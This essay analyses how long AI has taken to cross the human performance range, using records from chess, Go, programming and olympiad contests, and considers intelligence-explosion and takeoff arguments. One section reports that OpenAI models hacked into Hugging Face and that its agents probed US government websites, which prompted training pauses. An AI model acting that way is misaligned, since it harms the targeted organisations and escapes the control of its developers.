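The choice of unit can't change how long AI takes to cross the human range, because the crossing time is the width of the range divided by the speed, both measured in the same unit. In chess, crossing 1,500 points at an average of 37.5 points a year takes 40 years. Measured in computing power, the same range is about 27 doublings, which at two every three years also takes 40 years.

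The unit can, however, change how sudden the crossing looks. Suppose a program gains exactly 37.5 Elo points a year, starting from 1300. Its expected share of the points against a champion rated 2800 would be:

| Year | Elo rating | Points won against the champion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1300 | 0.02% |
| 20 | 2050 | 1.3% |
| 30 | 2425 | 10% |
| 40 | 2800 | 50% |

Almost four-fifths of the program's improvement against the champion comes in the last ten years. Someone who saw only those matches might think the program had suddenly crossed the human range, though its rating had been rising steadily for decades. On a scale like this, the rate of improvement keeps changing, so to calculate how long the crossing takes, we have to split the range into small steps, divide the size of each step by the rate at that point, and add up the times.

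We can't use the similarity of human brains to work out how wide the human range is or how fast AI will cross it. The similarity shows at most that people are close together in brain design. To turn that into a time, we would need to know how fast AI moves through the space of brain designs, but developers don't improve AI by turning one human brain into another. We also can't reliably convert differences between brains into years of engineering. In Grace's car example, the same difference in speed can take an afternoon or two centuries to close, depending on whether the slower car is a damaged copy of the faster one or an early design.

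In a 2013 paper, Yudkowsky argues that engineers should find each improvement no harder than natural selection did because, unlike evolution, they can plan ahead. A mutation that raises fitness by 3% takes about 875 generations to spread through a population of half a million. Evolution has also hardly ever produced a freely rotating wheel, because the intermediate stages are of little use.

Even if this limit holds, it is weak evidence about the distance from the village idiot to Einstein. If the two have a damaged and a good copy of the same brain design, evolution never had to redesign the brain to get from one to the other. A better comparison would be between a design whose undamaged copies perform like the village idiot and one whose undamaged copies perform like Einstein. The first design might resemble the brain of some extinct ancestor, so comparing living people can't show how much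 design work separates the two.

Other facts about people might be more informative. AI Impacts suggests that if people became much smarter by spending more energy on thinking, this would be a sign that larger AI systems could make big gains too. If human intelligence were rising quickly because of improvements to the brain's architecture, that would suggest such improvements are not very hard to find.

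## How long machines have taken to cross the human range

We can estimate how long AI takes to cross the human range in a field from past records, but not from comparing brains. In 2020, AI Impacts estimated crossing times for several fields by finding when a machine first attempted the task, when one reached the level of a human beginner, and when one matched the best human. The last two dates are often uncertain, and moving either can change the estimate by decades.

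### Chess

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that programs took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman level. The count starts in 1957 with the Bernstein program, probably the first to play complete games. A chart by Hans Moravec rates a program from that year at about 800 Elo, so machines may have played like human beginners as soon as they could play. However, AI Impacts could not find Moravec's sources, and another chart shows a machine rated above 1000 in about 1950.

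The count ends in 2006, when the program Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating list. The highest rating any human had reached by then was Garry Kasparov's 2851. The two ratings are not strictly comparable, because programs on the Swedish list play one another, and Regan points out in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* that such games have no connection to the human rating system. But matches against people support a date close to 2006. The computer Hydra beat the grandmaster Michael Adams 5.5–0.5 in 2005, and Deep Fritz beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, 4–2 in 2006.

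The crossing looks much shorter if it starts from a stronger player or ends with Kasparov's defeat by Deep Blue in 1997:

| Start of the count | Program that reached it | Years to 1997 | Years to 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner, about 800 | Bernstein program, 1957 | 40 | 49 |
| Weak amateur, 1239 | Mac Hack VI, 1967 | 30 | 39 |
| Master, above 2200 | Belle, 1983 | 14 | 23 |
| International master, above 2400 | HiTech, 1988 | 9 | 18 |

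The chess program Mac Hack won three, drew three and lost 12 of its tournament games in 1967. A year later David Levy, an international master rated 2380, bet that no computer would beat him in a match by 1978. He won the bet by defeating the program Chess 4.7. By 1988 Deep Thought had become the first computer to beat a grandmaster, Bent Larsen, under normal tournament conditions, and it later earned a grandmaster-level rating of 2552.

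Even then, experts disagreed about how much further machines would go. HiTech's builders concluded in 1990 that searching more moves ahead without adding chess knowledge would not produce a world champion "in any foreseeable time". Deep Thought's builders predicted that a deeper search would take their machine to a rating of 3400. Regan observes that Deep Thought's successor, Deep Blue, ended up between the two projections.

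Deep Blue lost to Kasparov in 1996, scoring 2 points out of 6, and won the 1997 rematch with 3.5. A one-point margin over six games doesn't show that it was the stronger player. Deep Fritz drew with Kramnik in 2002, and two other programs drew matches with Kasparov in 2003. Chess programs were par-human against world champions from 1996 to 2006, sometimes winning and sometimes losing, so they spent about a fifth of the 49 years in a narrow band at the top of the human range.

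Regan also estimates ratings from the quality of a player's moves, using the program Rybka 3 to evaluate them. By this measure, Deep Blue played at 2915 in the 1996 match and Kasparov at 2610, with error margins of 200 points or more on each. With a true lead of 305 rating points, Deep Blue would have been expected to score about 85%, but it scored 33%. Regan warns that the method measures accuracy more than the difficulty a player creates for an opponent, and that it really measures similarity to Rybka 3. The date when machines overtook people can therefore depend on whether accuracy or results are measured. It can also depend on the time limit, because programs were relatively stronger in fast games, where people had less time to plan.

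Ordinary computers crossed the human range in chess later than special-purpose machines did, and they improved gradually. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* uses the Swedish list to follow the best program on the ordinary hardware of each period. The best program in 1984 had a rating of 1631, and Shredder 9 had passed human level by 2005. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no sudden jump on the same list between 1984 and 2018 that equalled ten years of normal progress. The most notable jump, in 2008, equalled about four years of progress, and the list's organisers had introduced faster computers at about the same time.

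The best program on the list had reached 3558 by July 2020. The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) reports that an engine that started every game without one of its knights beat Hikaru Nakamura, then the world number two, 14–2 in online blitz, in which players have only a few minutes each. Under the Elo formula, that score corresponds to a lead of about 340 points, even with the handicap.

### When a person still helped the machine

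Kasparov responded to his defeat by promoting "advanced chess", in which each player consults a computer but decides the moves. He drew the first such match 3–3 with Veselin Topalov in June 1998. From 2005, "freestyle" tournaments let people combine any number of players and programs. A team of amateurs won the first major tournament, ahead of grandmasters, largely because of their skill with the software. Players called these human-machine teams centaurs.

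The human partner often contributed little chess judgement. According to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), the person's job was usually to decide which program to trust when programs disagreed. Engines then became so strong that this no longer helped. The choice of engine mattered again once there were engines that worked on quite different principles, but a program now makes that choice.

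It is hard to say when people stopped adding anything to human-computer chess teams. By 2013, the economist Tyler Cowen and others saw little remaining advantage for the teams, though Kasparov was still confident in 2017 that a team with a suitable operator could beat the best computers. In that year's Ultimate Challenge, a freestyle tournament, an unaided engine came first and the best centaur came third, but one tournament can't settle the matter. Comparing teams and engines across events is also difficult because thinking times vary. The computer tournaments in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* range from fairly fast games to ones with 105 minutes per player plus 15 seconds a move.

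If the advantage ended between 2013 and 2017, people could still improve the best machine's play for 7 to 11 years after machines overtook the best humans. On Arbital's scale, programs in those years were superhuman but not yet efficient.

### Draughts, Go and StarCraft

Draughts took slightly less time than chess. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) estimates that the crossing took about 38 years, and at least 33. The uncertainty is about when Arthur Samuel's early program could first beat novices. It probably could by 1956, when IBM demonstrated it on television, and in 1962 it beat a player who became Connecticut state champion four years later. The end point is 1994, when the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, before he withdrew because of illness. Chinook took the title without ever beating Tinsley, so AI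 Impacts treats it only as close to his level. In 2007, researchers proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.

Go is the clearest example of how much the starting point matters. Scott Alexander writes on Slate Star Codex that programs took six months to go from never having beaten a professional to beating the world's best players, but twenty years if the count starts when they lost even to children who gave them a large head start.

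Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, measures from an even lower level, that of human beginners, and finds that the crossing took more than 30 years. Programs were better than beginners by 1987, but nobody knows how much earlier they reached that level, because they rarely played in tournaments and so had no ratings. If the first Go program, from 1968, was no better than a beginner, the crossing took between 30 and 49 years.

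The point at which AI passed the top of the human range in Go is easier to date. In May 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in a three-game match. Three games are too few to prove that AlphaGo was stronger, but in October a new version won 89 of 100 games against the one that had played Ke. Grace reasons that the new version would beat Ke more than half the time if the old one would have beaten him in more than 11% of games.

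For the video game StarCraft, the start date is less certain and the end point falls short of the best human. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, estimates that the crossing took about 21 years. He counts from the game's release in 1998, because programmers told him that programs able to beat new players without cheating had been possible since then. He stops in December 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat the professional Grzegorz Komincz 5–0. Komincz was about 13th in that year's championship standings, so AI needed longer than 21 years to match the best player. The result also depends on the rules, since AlphaStar compares less well with people when it can't issue commands faster than they can.

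In *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, Grace (2015) estimated that machines took about two decades to cross the human range in backgammon. She found few tasks where the crossing took years rather than decades, and the clearest examples were easy or narrow tasks, such as arithmetic and simple board games.

### Pictures, eye scans and driving

Image labelling is one of the tasks on which AI crossed the human range quickly. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) finds that it took three years. ImageNet is a large collection of pictures, and in its best-known test a program makes five guesses at what each picture contains. AI Impacts set the bottom of the human range at an error rate of 19%, the median for five people from the organisation and its circle who took the test. The program AlexNet beat this in 2012 with 15.3%. AI Impacts set the top of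 the range at 5.1%, the error rate of the better of two trained annotators on 1,500 pictures. A program by He and colleagues beat this in 2015 with 4.5%.

Both human levels are uncertain. The five volunteers' error rates ranged from 11% to 26%, and they could take as long as they liked. If we start from the worst volunteer, the crossing began between 2010, when the best program had an error rate of 28.2%, and 2012, so it took between three and five years. The annotator is also a weaker benchmark than a chess champion. Almost nobody labels ImageNet pictures competitively, so we don't know how well a talented person could do after years of practice.

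Progress took much longer in screening for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* finds that programs started just below human expert level and took about ten years to reach it. The record doesn't cover the part of the human range below that starting point, but this doesn't explain why such a small step took so long.

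Reaching expert level in research did not guarantee a superhuman product. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* describes a test of seven programs on 311,604 images from American military veterans. Their sensitivity, the share of disease cases they detected, ranged from 51% to 86%, and most did no better than human graders. A field can therefore have programs below, within and above the human range at the same time, and where a program falls can depend on where it is tested.

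Driving has also taken a long time. In 2015, Grace described automatic driving as moving gradually through the range of human skill. Ten years later Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, published a comparison covering 56.7 million miles, in which its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers. The figures come from the company and cover only the places where it operates. They also compare its cars with typical drivers, not the best, and average safety is only one part of being able to drive anywhere.

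### Recent contests

Language models have gone through parts of the human range much faster. In February 2022, DeepMind estimated that its AlphaCode was about as good as the median contestant on Codeforces, a site for programming contests. In December 2024, OpenAI reported a Codeforces rating of 2727 for its o3 model, which would have placed it around the top 200. Both assessments were the companies' own.

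A stronger test came in September 2025 at the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest. The best student team solved 11 of the 12 problems. In a separate AI event that the organisers supervised, OpenAI's models solved all 12 and Google's Gemini solved 10. AI had gone from the level of a median contestant to that of the best student team in about three and a half years. But the type of problem matters. Two months earlier, the programmer Przemysław Dębiak had finished first, ahead of OpenAI's entry in second, in a ten-hour contest on a single open-ended problem.

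At the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AI systems went from silver-medal to gold-medal standard in a year. Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 out of 42 in 2024, one point short of gold. Two mathematicians marked the answers by the contest's rules, but people had first translated the problems into a formal language. The systems also took up to three days on some problems, while students get two sessions of four and a half hours for the whole contest.

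In 2025, Google's Gemini Deep Think read the Olympiad problems in ordinary language and scored 35 within the students' time limit. The Olympiad's coordinators marked its work. OpenAI claimed the same score, based on marking by three former medallists at its request. That was just enough for gold, but five students got full marks, so AI had not yet reached the top of the human range.

On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, the average person scored 60%. The best AI systems went from about 3% in May 2025 to over 80% in February 2026, so they passed the average in less than nine months. Some people scored well below 60% and others well above it, so this is not the time AI took to cross the whole human range.

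Forecasting was further from a complete crossing in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench measures how far predictions of real events are from the actual outcomes. In October 2025, superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction, had an average error of 0.081 on its scale. The best language model had an error of 0.101, which was better than the general public's.

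GPT-4 has outperformed ordinary people at persuasion. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate online against either a person or the model. When GPT-4 knew basic facts about its opponent, such as age and politics, it was more persuasive than a human in 64% of the comparisons that weren't ties. The human debaters were not professionals, so this trial can't show when AI reaches the top of the human range.

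### The crossing times compared

| Field | Start point | End point | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | Beginner, 1956–61 | Close to the world champion, 1994 | 33–38 years |
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the best human rating, 2006 | 49 years |
| Go | Beginner, 1968–87 | Best human, 2017 | 30–49 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner, 1998 | Strong professional, 2018 | About 20 years |
| Diabetic retinopathy | Just below expert | Expert | About 10 years |
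| Driving | Within the human range by 2015 | Safer than typical drivers in some places, 2025 (company figures) | At least 10 years |
| ImageNet | Untrained volunteer, 2012 | Trained annotator, 2015 | 3 years |
| Competitive programming | Median contestant, 2022 (company estimate) | Best student team, 2025 | About 3.5 years |
| Mathematical Olympiad | Silver standard, 2024 | Gold standard, 2025 | 1 year; top not reached |
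| ARC-AGI-2 | Far below average, May 2025 | Above average, February 2026 | 9 months; top not measured |
| Forecasting | General public | Superforecasters | Unfinished in October 2025 |
| Persuasion | Ordinary debaters, 2025 | Not measured in the trial | Unknown |

### Whether crossings have become faster

Much of the apparent acceleration in the table, from decades in the old board games to a few years or months in recent tests, comes from comparing different things. The crossings in chess and Go start with beginners and end with the best player in the world, while the Olympiad row covers only the distance between two medals. Even from chess to Go there is no clear acceleration, because Go could have taken anywhere from 30 to 49 years.

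Tests that people rarely practise also make the human range look narrow. If nobody had ever played chess seriously, and researchers had recruited beginners and trained a few of them to a rating of 1200, Mac Hack would have passed the best of them in 1967. The measured crossing would have been ten years instead of 49. ImageNet's three-year crossing is based on roughly this kind of range.

A commenter on Grace's 2015 article argues that the gap between a beginner and a chess champion reflects years of practice as well as any difference in general intelligence. The commenter compares this to a language model before and after extra training on British history. It might take decades of AI progress for the model without the extra training to match the one with it, but this wouldn't mean that the gap in general ability was wide. Long crossing times in chess are therefore weaker evidence about general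 AI than they first appear.

A list of completed crossings also makes recent crossings look faster than they are, because it leaves out the slow ones that haven't finished. If AI entered the human range in a field in 2012, the field can be on the list in 2026 only if the crossing took 14 years or less. Suppose crossings have always taken five years in half of all fields and 40 years in the other half. By late 2026, every completed crossing that began after 1986 would have taken five years, and slow crossings would seem to have stopped. Including unfinished fields such as driving reduces this bias, but nobody has a complete list of them.

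The choice of tests probably exaggerates the speed too. Researchers tend to build a benchmark when machines are bad at something but progress seems possible, so the record often starts shortly before a rapid improvement. Developers then put money and training into raising the published score. For example, ImageNet had an annual contest from 2010, and its results measure how fast AI improved on a task when many groups were competing. Fields without a public test get less of this effort, and researchers have fewer dated results to study. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a comparison of people and programs in five areas, found that researchers test some programs only against experts, so there is no record of when those programs passed beginners.

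A test score can also reach the human level long before the skill does. MIT's *Image recognition accuracy* reports that people still outperform object-recognition models in real use, even though the models do well on current datasets. One reason it gives is that nobody had measured how hard the pictures were for people. A dataset with too many easy pictures lets a model score well without learning to recognise the difficult ones. On this evidence, the three years models took to cross the human range on ImageNet apply only to that test, and crossing the range of human vision takes longer.

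Machines may also have crossed the human range unusually slowly in the old games. Grace notes that chess programs gained only 30 to 60 Elo points each time their hardware doubled in power. For people, she roughly estimates a gain of 300 points per doubling of brain size. Brain sizes typically vary by around 10%, so a doubling is about seven standard deviations. Brain size has a correlation of about one-third with intelligence, so those seven would correspond to about two standard deviations of intelligence, which might be worth 300 points. AI that gained as much from extra hardware would cross the human range several times faster than chess programs did. But Grace calls each step of the estimate problematic, and a correlation between brain size and intelligence doesn't show that enlarging a brain would make it smarter.

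Competitive programming gives the best evidence of a real acceleration. Its top contestants train for years, as chess players do, so this result, unlike the ImageNet one, can't be put down to weak or unpracticed human competition. The fairest comparison in chess starts from an average player, rated about 1500. Programs passed that level sometime between Mac Hack in 1967 and Belle in 1983, and took another 23 to 39 years to reach the top. The similar climb in programming took three and a half years, which is at least six times as fast. However, the contests don't cover most of what a working programmer does, and Dębiak's win shows that the date when machines reach the top depends on the problem.

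## Whether progress would stop, slow or speed up at the human level

Chess programs kept improving after they caught up with the best human players, though slightly more slowly. On the Swedish rating list, the best program gained about 58 points a year between 1984 and 2006, when Rybka 1.2 passed Kasparov's highest rating, and about 47 points a year from then until 2020. According to the 2002 argument, AI's overall level should also keep rising past the human level. That would be wrong if something about the human level held AI back. AI could also pass through the human range much faster than chess programs did if it took over the work of improving AI.

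### The coincidence argument

Yudkowsky argues that AI would stay at the human level only by coincidence, because something would have to block every route to further improvement at that point, including better programs, more hardware and an AI's changes to its own code. Human intelligence isn't evidence of such a limit, because humans were merely the first species able to ask about it. *Homo sapiens* has existed for a short time compared with *Homo erectus*, so evolution may not have had time to go further. Brains also face limits that computers don't. A human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, and a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal.

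However, a halt at the human level doesn't require every route to end there, because a route that fails earlier doesn't take AI past the human level either. It is enough that at least one route reaches the human range and none goes beyond it. Suppose there are five independent routes, each with a chance b of ending below the human range and a chance u of ending above it. Once any route has reached the range, the chance that AI stays there is

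((1 − u)⁵ − b⁵) / (1 − b⁵)

| Route ends below the range (b) | Ends within it | Ends above it (u) | Chance that AI stays in the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 40% | 5% |
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 39% |
| 89% | 1% | 10% | 7% |

A halt at the human level would not be a remarkable coincidence in the second row. It would be one again in the third row, where a route is ten times as likely to end above the human range as within it. The coincidence argument is therefore strong only if the human range is narrow compared with the range of ability above it that AI could reach.

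The calculation also assumes that the limits on AI have nothing to do with people. But human training data, human-made tasks, the nature of human understanding and human caution could each tie a limit to the human level, in which case a halt there would not be a coincidence.

### Learning from human text

A language model can do better than people even though it learns by predicting what they write, because it can average out their mistakes. Suppose that in every position 40% of chess players choose the best move and no more than 20% choose any other move. A model that learned these frequencies and always played the most common move would play the best move every time.

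In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a chess model only on games between players rated up to 1000, and it played at about 1500 when it always chose the move to which it assigned the highest probability. A model trained on games between players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them. The researchers attribute this to less variety in the stronger players' games. Choosing the most probable move in effect averages the players' choices, which removes mistakes that differ from player to player, but it can't remove a mistake that everybody makes or supply a good idea that nobody has had.

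Predicting text can also demand more ability than writing it. Yudkowsky gave the example in 2023 of a scientific paper that describes an experiment and then its result. The researchers learned the result by running the experiment, but a model has to predict it from the description. Perfect prediction would therefore require far more than human ability. This shows that the training goal sets no limit at the human level, though it doesn't show how close to perfect prediction a real model can get.

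Reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results instead of having it copy examples, can remove the need for human data altogether. One version of AlphaGo learned without any human games, starting with random moves and improving by playing against itself. It won 89 of 100 games against the version that had played Ke Jie. Its makers also trained a similar network on human games. That network was better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of training.

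The method needs a reliable way to score results, which much work outside Go lacks. Mathematics comes close, because a program can check a final answer. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning without any worked examples from people had raised its R1-Zero model's score on a 2024 American mathematics contest from 15.6% to 71%.

Such gains may partly come from using existing abilities more reliably. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) gave models many attempts at each problem. Models without reinforcement learning solved more of the problems at least once than models with it. But after much longer training, the model in *ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) solved some kinds of problem that the original model had failed at every attempt.

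Reliance on human data therefore need not keep AI at the human level in fields where a program can check the results. It could still slow progress in work such as long-term planning or choosing a research topic, where good feedback takes years or depends on human judgement.

### Tasks with a ceiling

Nobody can beat a perfect player at noughts and crosses, however intelligent they are. Some useful tasks have a similar limit. A competent adult can already spell common words or copy an address correctly almost every time, so AI can only match people on accuracy. On such tasks, AI could stay at the human level for ever.

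Forecasting accuracy has a ceiling too, because some events depend partly on chance. Superforecasters have an average error of 0.081 on ForecastBench, and nobody knows how much lower it could go. If the minimum were 0.075, a perfect forecaster would lead superforecasters by less than a third as much as superforecasters led the best language model of October 2025.

These ceilings would matter more if they applied to most tasks. When a task is limited only by nature, such as designing a drug or a battery, there is no reason for the best possible result to match the best that people have achieved so far. But people design exams and jobs for other people, and usually make sure that a competent person can do them. A measure based on such tasks will tend to flatten out near the human level even if AI's abilities continue to grow.

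A task can also have a ceiling on quality but not on speed or cost. If a doctor and a program both read every scan correctly, but the doctor takes five minutes per scan and the program takes one second, the program can read 300 scans in the time the doctor reads one. They would still get the same score on a test that measures only accuracy.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that there is no level of understanding above the human one. He calls people "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that any being could understand. He compares them to a simple general-purpose computer, which can run any program that a more advanced one can if it has enough time and memory. According to Deutsch, people could likewise differ from an AI in speed and memory, and could make up for this with better tools,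 but an AI couldn't have explanations that are forever beyond us, as ours are beyond a chimpanzee.

If Deutsch is right, human-equivalence is a stable category in one sense, because an AI either has this universal ability or lacks it, and one that has it understands the world the way people do. In Vinge's terms, Deutsch allows for weak superhumanity (a human-like mind running faster) but not strong superhumanity (a better kind of mind).

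This doesn't imply that AI would stay at human-level performance. A program that takes one second on a modern computer running a trillion steps a second would take about 32 years on an early computer running a thousand steps a second. Both machines can run the same programs, but only the modern one is fast enough to be useful for weather forecasting. Similarly, an AI that thought like a person but a hundred times faster could do a century's thinking in a year.

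It is also uncertain whether people are universal explainers. An explanation with a million interacting parts might be too complex for anyone to hold in mind. Deutsch could answer that people can write the parts down and use computers to work through them. But if the computers do most of the analysis, the comparison is no longer between an AI and an unaided person.

### Choosing to stop

AI could also stay near the human level without a coincidence, if people decided to keep it there. They might do so because AI at that level is already very useful, or because they think more capable AI would be much harder to control.

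In July 2023, OpenAI announced a plan that relied on AI at about this level. It wanted to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and run it on a very large scale to work out how to control more capable AI. It gave itself four years and promised a fifth of the computing power it had already secured. Under the plan, human-level AI was a step towards superintelligence, but that step had to last long enough for the research to be done. Running many copies would speed up the research. Ten thousand copies working at human speed for one month would do more than 800 years of work, though they couldn't shorten an experiment that took six months. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for the plan in May 2024.

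The pauses of 2026 were short, and none was meant to hold AI at the human level. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after discovering that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported in August that this pause lasted two weeks. The Associated Press reported another pause in September, after OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. Both times, OpenAI was reacting to what its models had done, not to how their overall ability compared with people's.

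Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called in September for the whole AI industry to slow down. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, disagreed. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, published the text of a statement warning that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to pace progress across the industry.

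Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* says a lasting pause would require leading developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, to be able to check that the others had stopped, and to agree on what should start and end the pause. The essay points out that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. Anthropic says it expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. If only one company stopped, another would take the lead.

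Even an international limit on training might not hold AI at one level. Suppose a treaty capped the computing power for each training run, but better methods made the same computing power three times as effective each year. After three years, a run within the cap would match one that had needed 27 times as much computing power when the treaty began. To keep the best AI at a human level for decades, governments would also have to restrict research or keep lowering the cap.

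### An equation for speed

If nothing stops AI at the human level, the time it spends there depends on how quickly it improves. Let C be AI's overall ability, with C = 1 at the bottom of the human range, and suppose that it grows according to

dC/dt = aCʳ

The left-hand side is the pace of progress. The number a is the pace when C = 1, and depends on things such as money, chips and the number of human researchers. The exponent r shows how strongly AI's present ability affects the pace. Each doubling of C multiplies the pace by 2ʳ.

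Two opposing effects determine r. More capable AI can do more research, which raises r, but further improvements may be harder to find, which lowers it. If the research that AI does grows in proportion to C, but the work needed for each improvement grows with the square root of C, then r is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the work needed grows faster than the research AI does, r is negative and progress slows.

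Rearranging the equation and integrating gives the time that AI takes to get from C₁ to C₂:

T = (C₂¹⁻ʳ − C₁¹⁻ʳ) / (a(1 − r))

When r = 1, this formula doesn't work, and the time is ln(C₂/C₁)/a instead. The table sets a at 1 per year.

| r | Effect on the pace when C doubles | From 1 to 2 | From 1 to 10 | From 10 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 1 year | 9 years | 90 years |
| 0.5 | Rises by 41% | 10 months | 4.3 years | 13.7 years |
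| 1 | Doubles | 8 months | 2.3 years | 2.3 years |
| 2 | Quadruples | 6 months | 11 months | 33 days |

If the best human is ten times as capable as someone at the bottom of the range, AI takes anywhere from 11 months to nine years to cross it, depending on r. If the best human is only twice as capable, the crossing takes between six months and a year for every value of r in the table. With a narrow range, the starting pace a matters more than feedback from AI's own research, because AI leaves the range before the feedback has much time to build up. Strong feedback mainly affects how far AI goes afterwards.

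The equation can only describe a limited period. At r = 2, C would become infinite after one year, which is impossible, so r would have to fall at some point. The value of r also depends on the scale used for C, just as the width of the human range does.

### The dispute over returns

Yudkowsky discussed a similar question in 2013, using a nuclear reactor as an illustration. A reactor's behaviour depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. For AI, k would be the amount of further improvement that each improvement makes possible. If k is below 1, one unit of improvement leads to a total of

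1 + k + k² + ... = 1 / (1 − k)

This comes to 2 units if k is 0.5 and 10 units if k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the total has no limit.

The delay between rounds also matters. In the first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the reaction doubled every two minutes, a rate this slow only because 0.6% of the neutrons appeared after a delay. If k had been 1.0006 without counting the delayed neutrons, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. In AI, a change to a program might take effect within days, whereas a new chip factory takes years to build.

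Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle", returns on effort grow only logarithmically, so k is below 1. A million times as much work might raise a result only from 1 to 7, the base-10 logarithms of ten and ten million. In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, and AI gradually speeds up the economy and its own development. In an "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1, with little delay between rounds. These outcomes roughly correspond to values of r well below 1, near 1 and well above 1.

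Yudkowsky himself argues for high returns. He says evolution didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so large gains in intelligence didn't require exponentially more effort. He also expects strong self-improvement to outperform the weak kind that produced farming, science and computers, because an AI could put its gains straight back into its own hardware and programs.

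Yudkowsky attributes the middle view to the economist Robin Hanson, but notes that Hanson hasn't confirmed the description. On this view, the world economy already consists of intelligent agents who reinvest what they gain, and it has grown roughly exponentially for decades. A single AI would contribute very little compared with more than seven billion people. As AI became cheaper, it would do a growing share of the work, and the growth rate would rise gradually. Hanson predicted in 1998 that the economy would eventually take between a month and a year to double.

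Even on this gradual view, AI could stay at the human level only briefly. A tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings, so if AI's ability grew as fast as Hanson's future economy, it would cross a tenfold human range in 3.3 months to 3.3 years. It would take longer if AI passed through the range before the economy reached these growth rates.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued for gradual progress in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He expected that before anyone built an AI that was extremely good at research, a slightly worse one would already be in wide use. He therefore predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He also doubted that the leap from chimpanzees to humans was a good guide to AI progress, because evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to develop technology, whereas many developers are trying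 to make AI useful.

Christiano argues against a sudden jump, but not against rapid progress. If AI starts speeding up research while it is still below human level, it will already be improving faster by the time it enters the human range. That would make its progress through that range more predictable, and possibly shorter.

There have been attempts to estimate the strength of the feedback. Davidson and Houlden (2025), of the research group Forethought, estimated how many times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort behind it doubles. They put this number, here called q, at about 1.2, with a plausible range of roughly 0.4 to 3.6. If AI does all the research, and twice the efficiency means twice the research, q converts to the exponent in the growth equation by

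r = 2 − 1/q

An estimate of 1.2 gives r ≈ 1.17, and r ranges from −0.5 to 1.72. With a = 1 per year, AI would take about 1.9 years to get from 1 to 10 on the central estimate, and from 1.1 to 20 years across the range. The available data therefore don't settle the dispute between Yudkowsky and his critics. They also measure the efficiency of software, which may not rise at the same rate as AI's overall ability.

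### AI doing AI research

Measuring how much faster AI research has become gives more direct evidence. Anthropic has published the most detail, but nearly all of its figures come from the company itself. In a June 2026 essay, it reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to its main codebase in May. In the second quarter, a typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the second figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

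Claude has improved most at research tasks with a clear goal. In one test, a model rewrites the training program for a small AI to make the program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents an open problem about using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had spent a week on it and closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

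Claude appears to be weaker at deciding what to do next. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked models to suggest a next step. A separate Claude judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A model with these results would win about 42% of comparisons on an even mix of the two kinds of moment.

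In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes the index's six levels, which range from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the fifth level, where Claude "leads", it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at this level rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

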